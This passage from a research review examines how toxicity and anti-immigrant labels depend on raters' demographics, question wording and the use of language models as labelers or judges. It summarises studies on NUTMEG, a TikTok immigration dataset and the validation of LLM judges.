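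The method can't compensate for missing votes. When the smaller group made up 30% of raters, five votes per item were enough to get 92% of its labels right. When it made up 10%, even 15 votes per item were too few, probably because many items had no vote from the group. This happens to about 17% of items with a 30% share and five votes, and to about 20% with a 10% share and 15 votes. Recruiting more members of the group would cost less than collecting more votes from everyone.

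Members of the simulated groups agreed with each other as much as NUTMEG assumes, but members of real groups agree less. Ivey and colleagues also trained classifiers on a real dataset, POPQUORN, and compared the predictions with each demographic group's votes. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority labels, MACE labels or individual votes. For offensiveness, which is closer to toxicity, there was no significant difference.

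In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement about the same text was associated with traits such as age, gender or race. No single trait accounted for more than 2.6% of the disagreement in POPQUORN, or more than 6.2% in any of their three datasets. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Telling a language model the raters' demographics therefore hardly helped it predict one person's answer, but it did improve estimates of how a whole group or population would vote, because individual differences average out.

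So NUTMEG can preserve a dissenting opinion only if the dissenter's group shares it. If a rater has firm standards that differ from those of other people her age or race, NUTMEG will treat her as inattentive. Since most disagreement about offensiveness occurs within groups, this will happen to many sincere dissenters.

### Describing a comment and judging it

The wording of the question can change the labels even if the raters come from the same pool. Platforms usually want to know whether a comment breaks their rules, but datasets often record whether it has some feature, such as obscene language. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking about the feature and then applying the rule automatically gives different answers from asking raters whether the comment breaks the rule.

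The researchers wrote four simple codes, covering clothing at work or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in a forum. Each code banned three features. The forum code, for example, banned obscene language, threats, and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion. The researchers gathered 2,000 items for each code, taking the forum comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Twenty people said which features each item had, without seeing any code, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported at least one banned feature. Another twenty people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

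People who only described the items reported more violations than people who judged them. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The gap remained even when the people describing the items were told the setting. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they pass judgment because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm somebody.

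Accidental errors could account for part of the gap. Someone who describes a comment answers three questions, and one mistaken "yes" is enough to create a violation. If people make this mistake on 3% of questions, a harmless comment will get a violation from about 9% of those who describe it, but from only 3% of those who judge it directly. Such errors can't easily explain the whole gap, however, because the people who judged violations also had to say which features were present, and they reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the people who only described the items.

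The difference carried over to classifiers. Balagopalan and colleagues trained one on each kind of label and tested both against people's direct judgments of whether the rule was broken. In all four settings, the classifier trained on descriptions was less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Across the settings, it lost as much accuracy as a classifier would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, training on direct judgments raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while switching to a larger language model raised it by 2.1. The evidence is weaker for comments than for meals or dogs, because the results varied a good deal between training runs and some statistical tests did not find the gap significant.

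Adding raters doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 54% of people say a comment contains obscene language, but only 46% say it breaks a rule against obscene language. The majority of a large enough panel will almost always answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Both gold labels are reliable, but a classifier trained on answers to the first question will remove a comment that most people would leave up.

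### Whose judgment to follow

Researchers can't use agreement figures to decide which of these standards is right, because the figures are symmetrical. In ModelCitizens, outsiders matched members on 72.5% of posts, so members also matched outsiders on 72.5%. Cohen's kappa is symmetrical too. Both measures show only how closely two sets of labels agree, so researchers have to choose the gold standard on other grounds.

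In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) let whoever runs the filter set how much weight each group's predicted judgment gets. Their classifier has one component for each group of raters and one for each targeted group, and it adds the two relevant components to predict how a particular group would judge a comment.

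These weights can determine what happens to a comment. Suppose the targeted group makes up 10% of users, and 70% of the group and 40% of everyone else call a comment toxic. Suppose both figures fall by 8 percentage points when people are asked instead whether the comment breaks the rules. The table shows the resulting share of votes against the comment.

| Whose votes count | "Is it toxic?" | "Does it break the rules?" |
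|---|---|---|
| Every user equally | 43% | 35% |
| Targeted group and others, half each | 55% | 47% |
| Targeted group only | 70% | 62% |

A platform that removes comments when the share is above one half would remove this one under three of the six standards and keep it under the other three. A forum that supports the targeted group might reasonably choose the bottom row, and a general news site might choose the top one. Pandya and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a live stream that tolerates no sexism and a large social network that wants to be sure most users would object. These are choices about whom the platform serves and which mistakes it would rather make. A labeler could reach 100% agreement with gold labels based on any one of the six standards.

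## Training labels written by language models

Labels written by a language model reflect the model's own standard as well as the rule in the developer's prompt. Many developers accept this because the labels are cheap. They use a large model to label thousands of comments, then train a small classifier on the results. The large model processes every comment in much the same way, so many of its errors will be systematic, and those don't average out in training as random errors do. Even so, some classifiers trained on model-written labels match or beat those trained on human labels.

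### Hostility to immigrants on TikTok

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model-written labels for the same comments. The comments came from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties, and a language model picked out the 25,974 that concerned immigration. The task was to separate hostility toward immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

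In a pilot, ten raters were asked only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and they struggled to agree. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.175. The researchers then asked two separate questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for instance through hostility, stereotypes or blame for social problems. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. When one commenter wrote that he was a foreigner himself and had never been unemployed, all six raters answered yes to the first question and no to the second. They also agreed that "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a far-right party) referred to immigrants, but split 4–2 on whether it portrayed them negatively.

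Six raters labeled 5,000 comments this way, without seeing any model's labels. Of these, 1,200 received three or six votes each, and their majority labels became the gold labels. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 on a set of 200 comments with six votes and 0.43 on the 950 with three. Alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected if the votes had nothing to do with the comments:

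$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 0.43 means raters disagreed 57% as often as they would have by chance. An independent expert relabeled 120 of the gold comments and matched the gold label on 96% of those with unanimous votes, but only 72% of those with split votes.

The other 3,800 comments received one vote each and became the human training set. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, answered the same two questions about every comment in the collection, under the same guidelines. Hakimi and colleagues then trained classifiers on human and model-written labels for the same 3,800 comments, and on model-written labels for all 24,774 comments outside the gold set. They fine-tuned four small pretrained models, ten times each. The 3,800 human labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labeled the whole collection for $28.

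### Agreement with gold and classifier performance

Among the 5,000 comments that people also labeled, the human labels matched only 61% of GPT-5.2's anti-immigrant labels, but people would match each other's about as rarely. Two raters disagreed on about 20% of the gold comments, and the average rater called about 24% of comments anti-immigrant. In half of the disagreements, or 10% of comments, the first rater said yes and the second said no. For every 100 comments, a second rater would therefore confirm about 14 of the first rater's 24 positive labels, or 58%.

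The table shows how often each labeler agreed with the gold standard, and the macro-F1 of the classifiers trained on its labels, averaged over the four pretrained models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for anti-immigrant comments and the F1 score for other comments.

| Training labels | Agreement with gold | Macro-F1, 3,800 labels | Macro-F1, 24,774 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, one vote each | 80–86% (estimate) | 0.732 | – |
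| GPT-5.2, two questions | 84.4% | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 80.3% | 0.710 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, no reasoning | 78.9% | 0.710 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 77.3% | 0.706 | 0.745 |

The human figure is an estimate because the single votes were on comments with no gold label. It assumes that raters are interchangeable and that any two of them disagree 20% of the time. One vote will then match the majority of three other raters 86% of the time if dissent is spread evenly over the comments, or 80% of the time if opinion is evenly split on 40% of comments and unanimous on the rest.

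GPT-5.2's two-question labels were thus probably about as close to gold as a single human vote, and classifiers trained on the same number of GPT-5.2 or human labels performed about equally well. For three of the four pretrained models, the difference in macro-F1 was at most 0.004. The fourth, ModernGBERT, scored 0.726 with human labels and 0.760 with GPT-5.2's, and it reached 0.771 with all 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels. Two of the others also did better with the larger set than with human labels, and they still did when the researchers scored them against soft labels instead of majority labels.

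The exception was german-bert, which scored 0.740 with human labels and 0.718 with the larger set from GPT-5.2. A few failed training runs may explain the lower score. Across all four pretrained models, scores with this larger set had a standard deviation of 0.053, about three times that with Qwen3.5's labels.

With 3,800 labels, the model-written sets that agreed better with the gold standard generally produced better classifiers. With 24,774 labels, this pattern no longer held. GPT-5.2's one-question labels had the lowest agreement, but they produced classifiers that matched or beat those trained on Qwen3.5's two-question labels on all four pretrained models. The average difference was only 0.01 on about 1,000 test comments, so this is weak evidence that the pattern reversed, but it shows that a lead of three percentage points in agreement did not guarantee a better classifier.

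### What the better prompt changed

Asking GPT-5.2 two questions instead of one raised its agreement with the gold labels by 7 points. For models trained on 3,800 labels, the change also raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.050, depending on the pretrained model. With the full set of labels, macro-F1 differed by at most 0.021 between the two prompts, and the one-question labels did better on german-bert.

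Nearly all the extra disagreement under the one-question prompt came from GPT-5.2 calling harmless comments anti-immigrant, which may be why the gap closed. When errors mostly go in one direction, as in the worked example, a classifier can still rank comments correctly, and a developer can compensate by moving the threshold. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the one-question labels needed a threshold of 0.55 to 0.65, compared with 0.47 to 0.56 for those trained on the two-question labels. A larger training set would help a classifier rank the comments correctly.

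The two sets of classifiers still made different mistakes. Those trained on the full set of one-question labels made about three false alarms for every hostile comment they missed, while those trained on two-question labels made about two, the same as classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that wants to avoid removing political speech should prefer the two-question labels even when macro-F1 is equal.

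Hakimi and colleagues credit the improvement to splitting the question, but they also changed the definition of "anti-immigrant." The one-question prompt included negative sentiment toward "immigration policies", whereas the two-question version asked whether the comment portrayed people negatively. GPT-5.2 labeled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant under the first prompt and 34% under the second, compared with the raters' 33%. Some of that drop probably came from using a definition closer to the raters'.

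Neither prompt brought the models' labels close to the raters' for comments about border control. Raters labeled 33% of these comments anti-immigrant, but the models labeled between 78% and 96% that way, including remarks such as "This border was protected before too." The guidelines listed demands for stricter borders as one form of negative portrayal, so the models may have applied the written rule more literally than the raters did.

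The classifiers learned this pattern, much as the one in the worked example learned to flag every "you". For those trained on the larger model-written sets, border comments' share of the false alarms was four to five times their share of the test, compared with 2.4 times for those trained on human labels. But the test included only about 11 border comments, and leaving them out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would not notice the problem.

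### Confident mistakes

The classifiers trained on model-written labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%, depending on the pretrained model. The share was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on the full set of labels from GPT-5.2, and 21% to 39% for those trained on the full set from Qwen3.5.

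This matters to a platform that lets the classifier decide when it is at least 90% confident and sends the rest to human moderators. With ModernGBERT, the moderators would see about 86% of the errors made by the classifier trained on human labels, but only 70% of those made by the classifier trained on GPT-5.2's labels, even though the second has the higher macro-F1.

Hakimi and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to training on model-written labels. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because these classifiers also had 6.5 times as many training comments as those trained on human labels. But the human raters applied different standards. The strictest rater called 37% of comments anti-immigrant, and the most lenient fewer than 18%. On welfare the gap was wider, at 65% against 18%. Similar comments therefore often got opposite labels, which keeps a classifier from becoming certain.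 A language model is more likely to give similar comments the same label, so the classifier can learn a sharper boundary, even where that boundary is in the wrong place. The random errors in Khan and Misri's experiment lowered confidence instead.

### When model-written labels train worse classifiers

Lu and Smith (2025) reached a less favorable result in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*. They trained RoBERTa on gold labels and on labels from two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On film reviews, which people can easily sort into positive and negative, accuracy was 93.8% with gold labels and about 93% with labels from either model. The differences were much larger on tweets sorted by whether they contained hate speech or offensive language.

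| Training labels | Accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs | Macro-F1 | Same prediction in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 91.1% | 0.2 | 75.2 | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 86.9% | 1.7 | 65.2 | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 83.9% | 5.3 | 56.5 | 77.5% |

When RoBERTa was trained on the smaller model's labels, its predictions for more than half of the tweets varied between training runs. The larger model's labels gave no better accuracy or F1. Lu and Smith found that both the labeling model and the classifier trained on its labels did badly on rare categories, which affect macro-F1 more than accuracy.

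Two differences help reconcile this with the TikTok result. GPT-5.2 is a far stronger model than either version of Qwen2.5, and the two teams compared model-written labels with different kinds of human labels. Lu and Smith tested the classifiers they had trained on gold labels against labels of the same kind. Hakimi and colleagues used single votes as their human training labels but majority labels for their test. Their result therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can replace one crowd worker per comment, but not that it can replace a panel.

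Lu and Smith also give a reason why adding more model-written labels eventually stops helping. Let $P$ be the probabilities of the gold labels given the text, $P_S$ those of the model-written labels, and $\hat{P}$ the classifier's predictions. The classifier's expected error is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel P_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \parallel \hat{P})\right]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. More labels bring the classifier closer to $P_S$ and shrink the second term. They don't affect the first, which is the distance between the model's labeling habits and gold.

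This argument is about probabilities and is weaker for yes-or-no answers. Randomly flipped labels also keep the first term above zero, but the classifier in the worked example still learned every right answer from them. The limit applies to yes-or-no answers only where systematic errors change which label is more common for a kind of comment. On the TikTok data, the classifiers had not clearly reached such a limit, since average macro-F1 rose with the larger training set for all four kinds of model-written labels.

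### Removing doubtful labels

One way to handle a model's doubtful labels is to drop them. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tried this in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, using GPT-4 on 14 classification tasks from social science. GPT-4 labeled each text three times, with some randomness in its answers. It gave the same label all three times for about 85% of texts, and these labels were markedly more accurate than the rest.

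The researchers trained BERT on all 1,250 texts per task, and again on only the slightly more than 1,000 consistently labeled texts. The filtered labels agreed better with the human labels, but average F1 fell by 0.004. F1 rose on five tasks, fell on seven and stayed the same on two. The largest fall was on hate speech, from 0.276 to 0.210.

Pangakis and Wolken conclude that these classifiers tolerate noisy labels fairly well. But the filter also removed up to a fifth of the training data, so better labels may have improved the classifiers while the smaller training set made them worse. The hate speech result is also fragile. Judging from the reported scores, only about 70 of the 1,000 test posts were hate speech, so classifying a few of them differently would change F1 noticeably. Still, GPT-4 was presumably least certain about borderline posts, and a classifier may learn where the boundary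 lies from those posts.

Replacing doubtful labels, unlike removing them, keeps the training set the same size. Lu and Smith replaced the labels that the 7-billion-parameter model was least certain about with gold labels. This can't have lowered agreement with gold, but accuracy on the toxicity task fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, while macro-F1 rose from 56.5 to 61.4. Scores varied so much between runs that neither change is strong evidence that the replacement had an effect.

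They had more success when they prompted the model several times with different examples and used human labels wherever its answer changed. Accuracy rose to 89.2% and macro-F1 to 74.1, close to the results with gold labels. A changed answer may be a better sign of a harmful error than low stated confidence, although this method may also have replaced more labels. The method is costly because the developer has to query the model repeatedly and pay people to label every text on which its answers differ.

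The benefit of cleaning labels depends on how many are wrong and in what way. In Khan and Misri's synthetic dataset, a second language model disagreed with the gold labels on 3.5% of test items. Judging by their experiments with deliberate errors, that many wrong training labels would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points if the errors were random, and by 1.3 points if they always replaced the right answer with its most confusable alternative. The real disagreements seemed to be a mixture of the two kinds, so cleaning such a dataset would improve accuracy only slightly. On questions with a list of named options, the second model chose the most confusable alternative in 16 of 33 disagreements.

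### Correcting real errors

Some datasets have many more errors, and correcting them does help. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examines four factual consistency datasets, which label whether a text is supported by its source. In one dataset, a source says that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", which is plainly wrong.

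The researchers combined the answers of four language models, each given four prompts, and looked for labels that differed from the combined answer. Two experts then checked these cases in a test sample, without seeing the original label or the models' label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. When the models' confidence that a label was wrong exceeded 95%, the experts also judged it wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

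For the training data, Nahum and colleagues made the corrections automatically. They either removed or flipped the labels that the models confidently rejected, then trained a small classifier on the result. With a high enough confidence threshold, both methods improved the classifier by up to 4%. Flipping worked better than removing, probably because it kept all the training examples. Making the same changes to randomly chosen labels produced no such gain, so the improvement depended on which labels they changed.

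The test is somewhat circular. The experts rechecked only labels that the models disputed, so an error that the models shared with the original dataset would have stayed in the gold labels. But the experts had the source and could check whether it supported the text.

The main difference between factual consistency and toxicity is that disagreements about consistency can be settled by checking the source. After the two experts discussed the disputed cases, their agreement on them rose from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.85. One could point to a line in the source that the other had missed, giving both a reason to choose the same answer. Two people who disagree about the budget comment have already read all of it. If they both recognize the insult but differ over whether it is bad enough to call toxic, they have nothing further to look up. Their kappa will rise if they agree on a rule or one gives way,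 but neither will have shown that the other made an error.

Automatic correction could therefore do harm on a subjective task. Suppose a developer applied Nahum and colleagues' method to the TikTok comments about border control. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 both called most of these comments anti-immigrant, under every prompt the researchers tried. If the models were confident, the method would change many of the raters' "not anti-immigrant" labels to "anti-immigrant". The new labels would be more consistent but further from the raters' standard. A developer can prevent this by having a sample of the proposed corrections checked by people from the group whose judgment the classifier is meant to follow.

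### A model's own idea of toxicity

Language models learn some notion of toxicity during training. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how far this notion limits them as labelers, using nine models and five datasets from settings such as social media, news comments and gaming. Each dataset has its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. For instance, "You are awful at this" may be toxic under an online game's rules, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

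The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how closely the explanation matched the dataset's official definition. Models with closer matches tended to label more accurately. Once the researchers controlled for differences between datasets, they did not find the same positive relationship between accuracy and signs that a model had memorized the dataset's text.

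Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes that models made with a basic prompt, and confident mistakes were especially hard to correct. In the TikTok study, the two-question prompt cut GPT-5.2's disagreements with gold by a similar proportion, about a third, from 22.7% of comments to 15.6%, although this reduction is net of any new mistakes. A remaining mistake does not always mean that a model resists correction, since no prompt can convey which raters happened to vote on a contested comment.

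Casanova and colleagues also gave models the wrong definition on purpose, such as a narrow definition of hate speech for a dataset about general toxicity. The models labeled fewer comments toxic when the definition was narrower and more when it was broader, but they were about as confident with the wrong definition as with the right one. A developer who describes the task badly will therefore get many wrong labels and will not be able to detect the problem from the model's confidence.

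A model's built-in notion of toxicity might also match some people's views better than others'. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, which covers two datasets on toxicity, one on offensiveness and one on politeness. They labeled the texts with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using three prompts for each model, and compared the labels with individual raters' votes.

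The models' labels did not consistently agree more with any one demographic group. They agreed somewhat more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the results for gender, race and education all fell between 0.46 and 0.55. Within each dataset, the three models mostly leaned the same way, which suggests that the lean came from the task or the pool of raters rather than from any one model. The choice of model and prompt mattered more than demographics, and disagreement among the raters mattered most.

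Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. Their result is reassuring about large, general biases, but the test could miss narrower ones because it put all non-white raters in one category and averaged over every text instead of looking separately at comments about a rater's own group. In ModelCitizens, members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed on more than a quarter of posts about that group. A model's labels could match the outsiders' on those posts and still look neutral on average.

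## Choosing an automated toxicity judge by its agreement with human labels

A developer can have a language model rate every comment directly, as a judge, instead of training a small classifier on the model's labels. Platforms use judges to filter comments and to estimate how often a chatbot's replies are toxic. Developers usually pick the judge that most often matches the gold labels on a few hundred items.

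*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains how choosing a judge by its agreement with human labels can lead to a poor choice. This can happen even if raters don't disagree with each other, because a single careful rater may find two answers reasonable, and most rating tasks make her choose one.

### Raters who accept both answers

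A rater who reads "Bless your heart, you actually believed the mayor" may think it could be either mocking or sympathetic. Or she may be sure it is mocking but unable to tell whether mild sarcasm counts as toxic under the instructions. Guerdan and colleagues call the first problem ambiguity, which comes from missing context, and the second vagueness, which comes from an incomplete definition. In either case, she could reasonably answer "toxic" or "not toxic".

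Most datasets use forced choice, so each rater gives exactly one answer. If a rater is unsure and picks "not toxic", her vote looks the same as that of someone who saw nothing wrong with the comment. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every answer that could reasonably apply. The unsure rater's set would contain both "toxic" and "not toxic", so the dataset would record her doubt.

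Guerdan and colleagues argue that a judge should match people's response sets, because whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat doubtful comments. A children's forum might remove any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic, while a political forum might keep any comment that most people could reasonably call harmless. Under forced choice, each rater settles the doubtful cases by a rule the forum doesn't know.

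Their model describes how people's views turn into votes:

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ contains the share of people who would give each response set after careful reading. $E$ contains the probabilities that a rater mistakenly reports a different set, and $F$ contains the probabilities that someone with a given set picks each single answer. $O$ contains the resulting vote shares.

Suppose that for the budget comment, 40% of people accept only "toxic", 40% accept both answers, and 20% accept only "not toxic", so 80% accept "toxic". If a tenth of each group mistakenly give one of the other two groups' responses, split evenly between them, the share accepting "toxic" falls to 78%. If everyone who reports both answers then has to pick one at random, only about 59% vote "toxic". In this example, the forced choice changes the result far more than the errors do.

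### Why votes don't reveal raters' views

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, and we know that people who accept both answers choose evenly between them. A very large panel casts 60% of its votes for "toxic". Each row of the table describes a population that would produce this result.

| Accept only "toxic" | Accept both | Accept only "not toxic" | Vote "toxic" | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
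| 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

More raters would make the 60% estimate more precise, but wouldn't help distinguish these populations. The votes give only one number, which isn't enough to determine two unknown shares (the third is whatever remains of 100%).

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, when raters make no errors, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task has as many options as there are possible sets. For a yes-or-no question, adding a third option for "both are reasonable" is enough. This is harder with longer scales, because three options can form seven response sets and five can form 31. For those scales, asking raters for every answer they accept is simpler.

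A tie-breaking rule can also help. If raters must choose "toxic" whenever they find that label reasonable, the share of "toxic" votes equals the share of raters who accept "toxic". That share is enough for the children's forum, but the political forum couldn't use the same votes because they don't show who also accepted "not toxic".

### Two judges in opposite orders

Suppose a developer tests two judges on 100 comments. Twenty are plain insults, 50 are harmless, and 30 are double-edged remarks like the budget comment. For each double-edged remark, 30% of people accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic", and 40% accept both. Three-quarters of those who accept both give the commenter the benefit of the doubt and vote "not toxic". Each remark therefore gets 40% "toxic" votes, so its gold label is "not toxic", although 70% of people accept "toxic".

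Judge A misses two of the insults and identifies only the harmless reading of the double-edged remarks. Judge B catches every insult but wrongly labels four harmless comments toxic. It identifies both readings of the double-edged remarks and labels them "toxic" when only one label is allowed.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with gold under forced choice | 98% | 66% |
| Right decisions for the children's forum | 68% | 96% |
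| Right decisions for the political forum | 98% | 96% |

A developer who chose by agreement with the gold labels would pick judge A, which would be slightly better for the political forum but much worse for the children's forum. Judge B interprets the double-edged remarks better, and its agreement is low mainly because it breaks ties differently from people. If judge B reports response sets, both forums can use it. The children's forum removes a comment whenever the set includes "toxic", and the political forum removes it only when "toxic" is the sole answer.

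The last two rows show what Guerdan and colleagues call decision consistency, the share of items on which the judge leads to the same decision as people's response sets would. They also consider using judges to estimate prevalence, or how common toxicity is. By the children's forum's standard, 50% of the 100 comments are toxic. Judge A would estimate 18% and judge B 54%. A judge can estimate prevalence well and still filter badly. If it flags ten harmless comments and misses ten toxic ones, its estimate is exactly right because the errors cancel out, though its estimates could show a false trend if the balance of errors shifted over time.

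Agreement with the majority label and closeness to the vote share can also rank judges differently, even when both are calculated from the same forced-choice votes. Suppose 55% of people vote "toxic" on a comment. One judge answers "toxic" 95% of the time and another 45% of the time. Only the first judge's usual answer matches the majority label, but its rate is 40 points from the vote share, while the second judge's is 10 points away.

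Guerdan and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible unless one measure always rises when the other does. If two measures rank two judges differently on some item, they will also rank them differently on a dataset made up entirely of such items. The proof doesn't show how often reversals happen.

### Simulated judges

Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 judges rating 100 items, in tasks with two to ten options, to find out when choosing a judge by agreement gives a poor one. They drew people's views of each item at random and created the judges by adding different amounts of noise to those views. They also varied how people and judges chose between answers when they accepted more than one. If "toxic" was among those answers, a rater might pick it about half as often as chance, as often as chance, or twice as often as chance. The researchers then chose a judge by each measure of agreement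 and checked how well it performed in use.

The judges chosen by each measure were similarly good when the task had an option for every response set, or when people and judges broke ties in the same direction. When they broke ties in opposite directions, choosing a judge by its agreement with majority labels gave clearly worse results. In one such comparison, four judges shared the highest agreement, so agreement couldn't identify the one that performed best.

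In the first version of the paper, increasing the number of ratings per item from one to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change the researchers tested. One rating per item on a task with a complete set of options worked as well as three on a task with an incomplete set. A project with one rating per item and an incomplete set of options may gain more from extra raters than from a better measure of agreement.

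Rater errors mattered less than forced choice, even when raters reported the wrong set 30% of the time. But this result depends on how Guerdan and colleagues built the simulation. Only the human raters made errors, and the judges' noise was unrelated to those errors, so the errors could do little to raise any judge's agreement with the raters. If raters often took "you" as an attack, as in the worked example, a judge that did the same would match them more often and look better than it was. The researchers derive a condition under which errors preserve the ranking, and say the question needs more study. Errors that favored "toxic" also had a large effect on prevalence estimates.

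The assumption that judges make no errors is also doubtful. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that language models give inconsistent scores when they judge the same text repeatedly, and that in the worst case the scores are almost arbitrary. The simulation treats all of a judge's variation as a real spread of views, but a platform that queries the judge once per comment may act on an answer that a second query would change.

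### Five judges on Civil Comments

Guerdan and colleagues first tested their argument on real comments with five judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Mistral Large. The human votes came from Civil Comments, whose raters could answer "Hard to Say". Some raters may have chosen this because they accepted both "toxic" and "not toxic" as answers. But the researchers could recover only three categories from the data: "very toxic", "toxic", and "not toxic" combined with "hard to say".

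They therefore had to assume how many people in the combined category would have accepted "toxic". They call this share the sensitivity parameter, $\beta$. If a share $p$ of raters voted "toxic" or "very toxic", the share who accept one of those answers is

$$p + \beta(1-p)$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, for example, a comment with 40% toxic votes has an acceptance of $0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 58\%$. The table shows the decision consistency of the judge that each measure picked when a platform removes comments with an acceptance of at least 50%. The first row, calculated from the formula, gives the share of toxic votes a comment needs to reach that threshold.

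| | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic votes needed for removal | 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| Best of the five judges | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Judge picked by match with majority labels | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Judge picked by divergence of vote shares from its answers | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
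| Judge picked by squared error on response sets | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Selecting the judge that best matched majority labels always led to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was the best choice for $\beta$ up to 0.2. At 0.3, Mistral Small was better, and choosing by majority labels reduced decision consistency by 0.29. At 0.4, the reduction was 0.58.

Comparing the judges with vote shares didn't reliably solve the problem. The table uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of people's votes from the judge's answers. Mistral Small always ranked first on this measure, and it was the best judge at the two highest settings but matched only 6% of decisions when $\beta$ was zero. The divergence also depends on which set of probabilities comes first, and with the order reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at every setting.

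The last row is more surprising because it uses the kind of measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend. This measure compares the share of people who accept each answer with how often the judge accepts it, and averages the squared differences. At $\beta = 0$, selecting by this measure gave a judge that was right on 6% of comments, although another was right on 61%. This could happen if many comments were near the threshold. If 45% of people accept each answer and the judge accepts it 55% of the time, the squared error is small, but a threshold between the two makes every decision wrong. A more decisive judge may have a larger average error but be on the right side of the threshold more often.

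The researchers later extended the study to 11 rating tasks, including factual accuracy and the relevance of summaries. Of eight judges tested on Civil Comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice ratings and Mistral Small ranked seventh. By response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decision consistency was 30% lower than Mistral Small's. In the published version, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models and found that choosing a judge by forced-choice ratings led to a loss of up to 31%. These are the largest losses, so they aren't estimates of what a typical developer would lose.

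### How much depends on the assumed parameter

The comparison depends strongly on $\beta$. Mistral Small's answers don't change with $\beta$, yet its decision consistency rises from 0.06 to 1.00 as $\beta$ increases. A higher $\beta$ can only turn harmless comments into toxic ones, so about 94% of the comments must have changed from harmless to toxic, and Mistral Small must have flagged all of them.

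At $\beta = 0.4$, a program that flagged every comment would therefore have done about as well as the best judge. At $\beta = 0$, a program that flagged nothing would have been right at least 94% of the time, far more often than any of the five judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which flagged roughly four comments in ten, did better at the low settings because few comments counted as toxic there. So the table is weak evidence of which model could tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

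The choice of comments helps explain such large changes. For the extended study, Guerdan and colleagues selected Civil Comments items with an "observed agreement level" between 0.2 and 0.5. If this level is the share of toxic votes, hardly any of the comments count as toxic at $\beta = 0$, and all of them do at $\beta = 0.4$, because a comment with 20% toxic votes then has an acceptance of 52%. Most comments in the full dataset are harmless and uncontroversial, so the choice of judge would probably matter less there.

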